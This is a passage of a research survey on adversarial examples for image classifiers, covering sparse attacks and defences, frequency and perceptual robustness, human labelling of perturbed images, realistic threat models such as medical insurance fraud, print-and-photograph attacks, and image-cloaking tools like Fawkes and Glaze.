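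Suppose the products are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to 0.7. If an attacker changes one input so that 0.3 becomes −0.9, the sum falls to −0.5 and the decision reverses. With k = 1, truncation gives 0.5 before the attack. After the attack, it discards −0.9 and one of the 0.2s, leaving a sum of 0.2, so the decision stands. Beliaev and colleagues prove that truncation is close to optimal for a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes when the number of inputs is very large, but the proof doesn't cover deep networks.

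They combined truncation with adversarial training on a VGG network for CIFAR-10. The attack was Sparse-RS, the random search described earlier, with a budget of three:

| Queries allowed | Adversarial training alone | With truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 64.45% | 77.73% |
| 1,000 | 52.73% | 71.67% |
| 5,000 | 39.65% | 67.77% |

Truncation lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 87.68% to 87.27%. But robust accuracy was still falling at 5,000 queries, so an attacker allowed more queries would probably do better. Beliaev and colleagues also used Sparse-RS for training, which makes it a less independent test. Against the pointwise attack, restricted to valid pixel values, the median number of changes needed rose from 3 to 17.

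The measured robustness of an earlier defence, analysis by synthesis, depended heavily on the attack used to test it. The defence classifies a digit by finding the class whose generative model reproduces it best. Its reported robust accuracy on MNIST was 78%, but Beliaev and colleagues reduced it to 45% using Sparse-RS with a budget of 12.

### Noise, fog and frequency

Robustness also carries over unevenly between fine and smooth patterns. Sharma and colleagues' smooth perturbations fooled the hardened networks of 2017 about as well as they fooled ordinary ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how sensitive networks are to each frequency separately.

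They take a single wave pattern U, scale it to a fixed L2 size v, and add it to or subtract it from each test image:

x′ = x ± vU

Repeating the test for every frequency and direction gives a map of error rates, with the smoothest waves at the centre and the finest at the edges. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with random noise both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies, but not to low ones.

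The same pattern appeared with everyday corruptions. Both kinds of training improved accuracy on images with noise or blur, which mostly affect fine detail, and reduced it on images with fog or low contrast, which mostly affect smooth content. This is plausibly because a network that learns to ignore fine detail has to rely more on smooth content, which fog disturbs.

Ordinary networks can use fine detail. Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested a network on the results. It reached more than 50% accuracy using patterns that people could barely see.

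Training on smooth noise may not make a network robust to smooth corruptions such as fog. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy on foggy images did not improve, because fog does more than add a random pattern. Training with a varied set of image changes, chosen to improve accuracy on clean images, gave better results across the corruptions. None of these corruptions comes from an attacker, however, and a network that classifies foggy images well may still fail against a smooth perturbation designed to fool it.

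### Training against a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover many kinds of small change with one budget. Instead of a norm, they limited the LPIPS distance, which compares two images by their features inside a neural network:

maximise loss(x′, y) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

This budget can include slight shifts and colour changes as well as faint noise. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested viewers and found that the distance agreed well with how noticeable different attacks were to them.

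Finding the worst image within this budget is harder than with a norm, because nobody can simply clip an image to a given LPIPS distance. One of their attacks, a version of PGD, approximates the distance near the current image, takes the best step under that approximation, and then moves back inside the limit. The other, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, replaces the limit with a penalty:

maximise loss(x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

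The penalty is zero when the distance is within the limit ε and grows beyond it. For example, with ε = 0.5 and λ = 10, an image with a loss of 3.0 at a distance of 0.6 scores 2.0, so it ranks below an image with a loss of 2.5 at a distance of 0.5, which has no penalty. The attack tries different values of λ to find a high-loss image within the limit.

Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack for the inner maximum. It can measure distance with a separate fixed network, such as AlexNet, or with the classifier's own features as it trains.

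Laidlaw and colleagues tested the trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes. The attacks included L∞ and L2 perturbations, small spatial distortions and recolouring, none of which they had used in training. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each image, perceptual training gave more than twice the accuracy of the next best network that had not trained on those attacks.

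This is good evidence that a broader budget gives broader protection, but the protection was weak. On CIFAR-10, the networks classified fewer than a third of the images correctly under the combined attacks. They did worse against L∞ perturbations than networks trained for those alone, and the Lagrangian attack fooled them on most images. The perceptual budget may also contain many of the images that the attacks "not seen in training" produce, so those attacks may not be entirely new to the networks.

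Later work also casts doubt on broad robustness. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but under the worst attack the networks did worse than random guessing. The worst case depends heavily on the strongest settings, so this result is weaker evidence about changes that people would overlook. The attacks on LPIPS described earlier are a more direct problem for perceptual training, because the network trains on the wrong images if the budget includes visible changes that are wrongly measured as small.

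### When people make the same mistake

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 might stay below 100% even for a perfect classifier, because some permitted perturbations change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues arrived at this possibility by studying how robustness grows with network size and the amount and quality of training data. They trained their best network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, and it reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. MeanSparse later raised this figure to the current record.

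They predicted from the trend across many smaller networks that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, no matter how much computing power researchers used. Even matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available at the time.

To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people and GPT-4 labelled each altered image, and the people also rated their confidence as high or low. On average, the people labelled about 64% of these images correctly. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

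Bartoldson and colleagues called an altered image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. A perturbed image of a horse might look like a different animal, for example. Most of the rest showed nothing that people could clearly recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

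All three people belonged to the research team. They were about 25% less accurate on the altered images than on the clean versions, which implies that they got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that some are hard to recognise before any attack, so some of the mistakes on the altered images were not caused by the attack. The agreement between the predicted limit and the human estimate may be partly a coincidence.

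The perturbations still have an effect too large to dismiss, even with changes of at most 8 steps, compared with about 25 in Sharif and colleagues' L∞ test. Hardening the network probably contributed, because when faint, meaningless patterns no longer fool it, an attack has to alter features that people also use.

A single budget for every image can therefore be too large for some pictures and too small for others. Changing each pixel by up to eight steps can make an ambiguous 32 by 32 picture of a horse look like something else to people, yet the benchmark still counts the original label as correct. Shifting a striped pattern by one pixel changes nothing that matters but far exceeds the budget, so the benchmark never tests whether a classifier still labels the pattern correctly.

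## When does an attack need to be invisible?

An attack needs to be invisible only when somebody who could stop it will look closely at the image. Many attackers face no such person, or can fool one with a visible change that looks innocent. Invisibility matters more for some kinds of medical fraud and for people who alter their own pictures to protect them.

### Few attackers are bound to a small change

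Gilmer and colleagues found that nearly every paper on defences assumed the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and can only make changes with a small norm. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face that limit, and were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". A faint change can give an attacker deniability and delay discovery, but if no faint change works, the attacker can make a larger one or start from a different picture.

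The usual example of an adversarial attack is a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows them over.

In other examples, a change that people can't see would work against the attacker. If a bank's software misreads the amount on a cheque, a teller who looks at the picture will see the mismatch and reverse the payment. A traditional forgery could fool both the software and the teller. At a guarded entrance, a good prosthetic disguise gets past the guard as well as the camera.

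The simplest attack is to submit unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of clean images, so 20 random images would include at least one mistake about 93% of the time. With an error rate of 5%, the figure would be 64%. A defence that lowers clean accuracy therefore makes this attack easier. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists similar guessing, along with rotations and shifts, among the attacks that work on image classifiers.

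Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' hardened MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels from the digit's strokes, but allowed changes of any size. People could still read the digits, yet the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six queries.

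### The case for testing small changes

An attacker who may change an image in any way that preserves its content can also use small perturbations. A network's accuracy against this attacker therefore can't be higher than its accuracy against small perturbations alone, so a network that fails against small perturbations can't be trusted when larger changes are allowed. But a network that resists small perturbations can still fail against larger changes, as the MNIST network did.

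Small perturbations are also convenient because they usually leave the true label unchanged, so nobody has to check each altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues intended small perturbations as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues judged in 2018 that the solutions hadn't carried over.

Finally, changing every pixel by 1/255 doesn't change a person's answer. If it changes a network's answer, the network must be relying on something that people don't use. This makes small perturbations a good test of what a network has learned, whether or not anyone would attack it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that such mistakes are worth removing, but they object to presenting the work as security research without naming a plausible attacker. That objection is hard to answer for most of the examples they examined.

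Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with the others about the test set attack. He argued that security depends less on how many errors exist than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. FGSM examples occupy no volume in the space of possible images, but an attacker can produce one on demand.

He proposed choosing between models according to how often attackers are likely to appear. If a share p of the images come from an attacker, the expected accuracy is

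(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

Suppose an ordinary network scores 95% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones, while a hardened network scores 87% and 46%. The hardened network gets more images right overall only if attackers supply more than about 15% of them. In a published comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the break-even point for one defence was 7.1%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, so a defence could be justified at a much lower share if a single successful attack would do great harm.

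### Who looks at the image?

How well an attacker has to hide a change depends on who inspects the image and whether they can compare it with the original:

| Who checks the image | Original available? | Example | What the change must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | Unlocking a stolen phone with a false face | Fool the software |
| A willing audience | No | Viewers of a pirated boxing match | Leave the match watchable |
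| A guard or moderator | Usually not | A banned visitor in disguise | Look like a real input |
| A medical expert | Sometimes | A scan sent to an insurer | Look real and not contradict the software's answer |
| The picture's owner | Yes | An artist protecting a painting | Be faint enough for the owner to accept |
| Software with a record of the original file | Yes | A hospital archive | Nothing works, however faint the change |

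Software can also check an image for perturbations without having the original. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, a study of cancer imaging, found that detectors caught perturbations above a certain size with high accuracy. An attacker may therefore need a small perturbation even when no person will look at the image.

### Medical images

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, describe one of the more convincing reasons to hide a perturbation. An insurer might pay for an operation only if a classifier confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest doctor could send in another patient's scan, but X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often distinctive enough to identify a patient, so the insurer could check them against earlier ones. A faint perturbation leaves the patient's own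 scan recognisable. If the doctor alters only borderline cases, on which specialists disagree, even an expert reviewer could hardly say that the classifier was wrong.

Finlayson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers for three diagnoses and attacked them with PGD at a budget of 0.02, about five of the 255 steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also tried conspicuous patches. For the transferred attacks, they used a separately trained network of the same design, which makes transfer easier. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy:

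| Diagnosis | Clean images | PGD, white-box | PGD, transferred | Visible patch, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| Collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% | 1.37% |

The visible patches transferred better than PGD for two of the three diagnoses. Patches cut from ordinary medical images left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain this result. An attacker who expects no human review would therefore have little reason to choose the faint perturbation. Finlayson and colleagues describe the PGD images as imperceptible "qualitatively", but did not test this on doctors.

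One suggested defence is for scanners to store a hash of every image, a short code computed from the file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, so an invisible perturbation would be as easy to detect as a large one. A patch fixed to the camera lens would get around this, because it alters the picture before the scanner computes the hash.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that a specialist may easily catch an invisible attack, because the scan still shows a tumour that the software fails to report. This holds for clear cases but not for the borderline ones that Finlayson and colleagues have in mind. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* likewise warns that attacks could harm patients, especially where no human expert is involved.

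Zhou and colleagues instead used a generative network to insert cancerous tissue into mammograms or remove it. This changed the software's diagnosis in 251 (69.1%) of the 363 cases it had originally got right. Five breast-imaging specialists, asked whether images were real, identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones as fake. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because the specialists also failed to recognise some genuine mammograms as real. In a session with only genuine images, each specialist recognised at least half, and the best two recognised about 90%.

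These mammograms aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. If the alteration removes a tumour convincingly, a doctor who sees only the altered picture won't find one either. Software that finds no tumour has then classified the picture correctly, even though the patient has one.

Researchers also attack medical networks that nobody has an obvious motive to fool. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that helps hospitals choose the radiation dose for CT scans. The network predicts how confident a person would be, on a scale from 0 to 3, that a faint insert is present in a scan of a plastic test object. FGSM changed the predicted score for up to about 75% of scans at budgets between 0.002 and 0.05. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack succeeded on 52% of scans. Adversarial training reduced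 that to 7%, and the network still performed its task about as well as before.

This is a good use of small perturbations to test reliability, but the 75% figure needs some care because it counts a change from 3 to 2 as a success, and such a change may matter little in practice. Balli and colleagues call the perturbations visually imperceptible without testing this on anyone, although a budget of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 steps in pixel value. People had already scored the original scans for the study, so they could have scored the altered ones in the same way.

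### What survives between the file and the model?

A perturbation that works on the attacker's computer may weaken or disappear before the image reaches the model.

Rounding to 8 bits can undo the faintest attacks. In part of their study, Balli and colleagues used a budget of 0.001, a quarter of an 8-bit step, so exporting those scans as 8-bit pictures would restore the originals. CT scanners usually store many more than 256 levels, so such a change might survive in a scan's original format.

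Resizing averages neighbouring pixels. Suppose a program halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels. Changes of +8, −8, −8 and +8 within a block cancel out, while a change of +8 to all four pixels remains at +8. If the signs are random, the remaining change is typically about 4.

JPEG compression rounds DCT coefficients, which can erase or enlarge an attack's changes. If the attack raises a coefficient from 3.1 to 3.4 rounding steps, both values round to 3 and the change is lost. If it raises a coefficient from 3.4 to 3.7, the rounded value goes from 3 to 4, so the change grows to a full step. Small changes to fine patterns usually vanish, so low-frequency attacks survive compression better.

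Kurakin and colleagues measured such losses with a "destruction rate", the share of adversarial images that fooled Inception v3 but were classified correctly after a transformation. At a budget of 16 steps, changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the images made with FGSM or BIM. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% of the images made with iterative methods.

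#### Printing and photographing

Kurakin and colleagues also printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Codes in the corners of each sheet let a program crop the pictures automatically. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images. The table shows the share of successful attacks that the process destroyed:

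| Budget, in steps of 1/255 | FGSM | BIM | Iterative attack aimed at the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

The perturbations that worked best after being printed and photographed were the ones people are most likely to notice. With FGSM at 16 steps, the network misclassified about 64% of photographs of the altered prints, compared with 20% for the unaltered prints. At 2 steps, it misclassified 45%, compared with 34% for the unaltered prints, so the attack added only about 11 percentage points.

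An attacker can also select images that the network misclassifies with at least 80% confidence before printing. This lowered FGSM's destruction rate at 16 steps to 5.1% but raised BIM's from 40.4% to 60.0%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that BIM achieves such confidence through fine adjustments that printing destroys.

The perturbations were not prepared for the camera, so a more specialised attack could do better. But the conditions were easy. Wiyatno and colleagues note that these prints seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle.

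Road signs are a harder test. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes altered signs that often fooled classifiers in drive-by tests, but also an earlier claim that such attacks don't threaten moving cars because the view keeps changing. Both can be true if the perturbations differed in strength. Gilmer and colleagues call the altered signs "far from subtle", and large changes should still fool a classifier at distances and angles where faint ones would fail.

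### Images uploaded to platforms

People who upload banned material can usually alter it visibly, as can someone who streams a boxing match illegally. Gilmer and colleagues add that a site may ban an uploader after the first attempt, which would rule out attacks that need thousands of queries. The site will probably also resize and compress the picture.

*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) includes this processing in an attack on detectors that tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs. Its perturbations work on average across many resized, compressed and screenshot-like copies. Each perturbation stays inside a strip at the top or bottom of the picture, where a meme might have a caption, and changes no pixel value by more than 16/255.

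Budhkar and colleagues report two different results for what appears to be the same attack on one detector. In one table, the detector accepts 78% of the altered fakes as real, and in the other it accepts 35.6%. The second figure is more plausible. The first table also gives an overall accuracy of 88.5%, but in a test set with equal numbers of real and fake images, a detector that misses 78% of the fakes can be at most 61% accurate. The second table's accuracy of 82% is consistent with missing 35.6% of them. Even at 35.6%, the attack had a large effect, since the detector accepted only 1% of unaltered fakes in that test. They don't report how well an attack that ignores the processing would have done, so the benefit of preparing for it is unknown.

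The study also shows how researchers still choose a visibility limit. Budhkar and colleagues call changes of up to 16/255 within a narrow strip subtle and visually plausible, but they didn't measure perceptual distance or test viewers. In Dutta and Zhang's experiment, people who compared pictures with the originals nearly always spotted ordinary patches with the same limit. Someone scrolling past a meme would have no original to compare it with and would look less carefully. They also wouldn't be surprised by a visible caption, so an attacker might not need faint noise.

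### Pictures altered by their owners

Some people add perturbations to their own pictures to stop AI systems from using them. The owner has the original and cares how the altered version looks, so a side-by-side comparison is more relevant here than in most attacks. The change still doesn't have to be invisible, because the owner can accept a visible one.

Fawkes alters, or "cloaks", photographs of faces so that a face recognition system trained on them learns misleading features and should fail to recognise the person in ordinary pictures. *Fawkes* (2020) tested this on commercial services with photographs of one of its authors. Against Face++, the normal cloak protected 0% of the pictures, while a more robust version protected 100%. The method can therefore work on a real service, but one person's photographs are a small sample.

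Glaze alters paintings so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong style. In a survey reported in *Glaze* (2023), over 92% of 1,156 artists found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, and over 88% wanted to use the tool. The tool's developers ran the survey, and it measured whether artists would accept the changes, which they might do even if they could see them. PhotoGuard (Salman et al., 2023) perturbs a photograph so that an image generator used to edit the photograph produces unrealistic results.

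How long the protection lasts is a more serious problem than how it looks. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the side that moves second has the advantage, because it can adapt to what the other has done. The owner of a picture has to move first and can't update the perturbation in copies other people have already made, while developers can keep improving their models.

Later tests support this concern. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reported in 2021 that newer face recognition models could overcome Fawkes, even on photographs people had already posted. In 2024, Hönig and colleagues found that readily available image-processing tools greatly weakened Glaze and similar protections. PhotoGuard's developers acknowledged that cropping or filtering a picture might remove its protection, and that a perturbation made for today's generators might not work on future ones.
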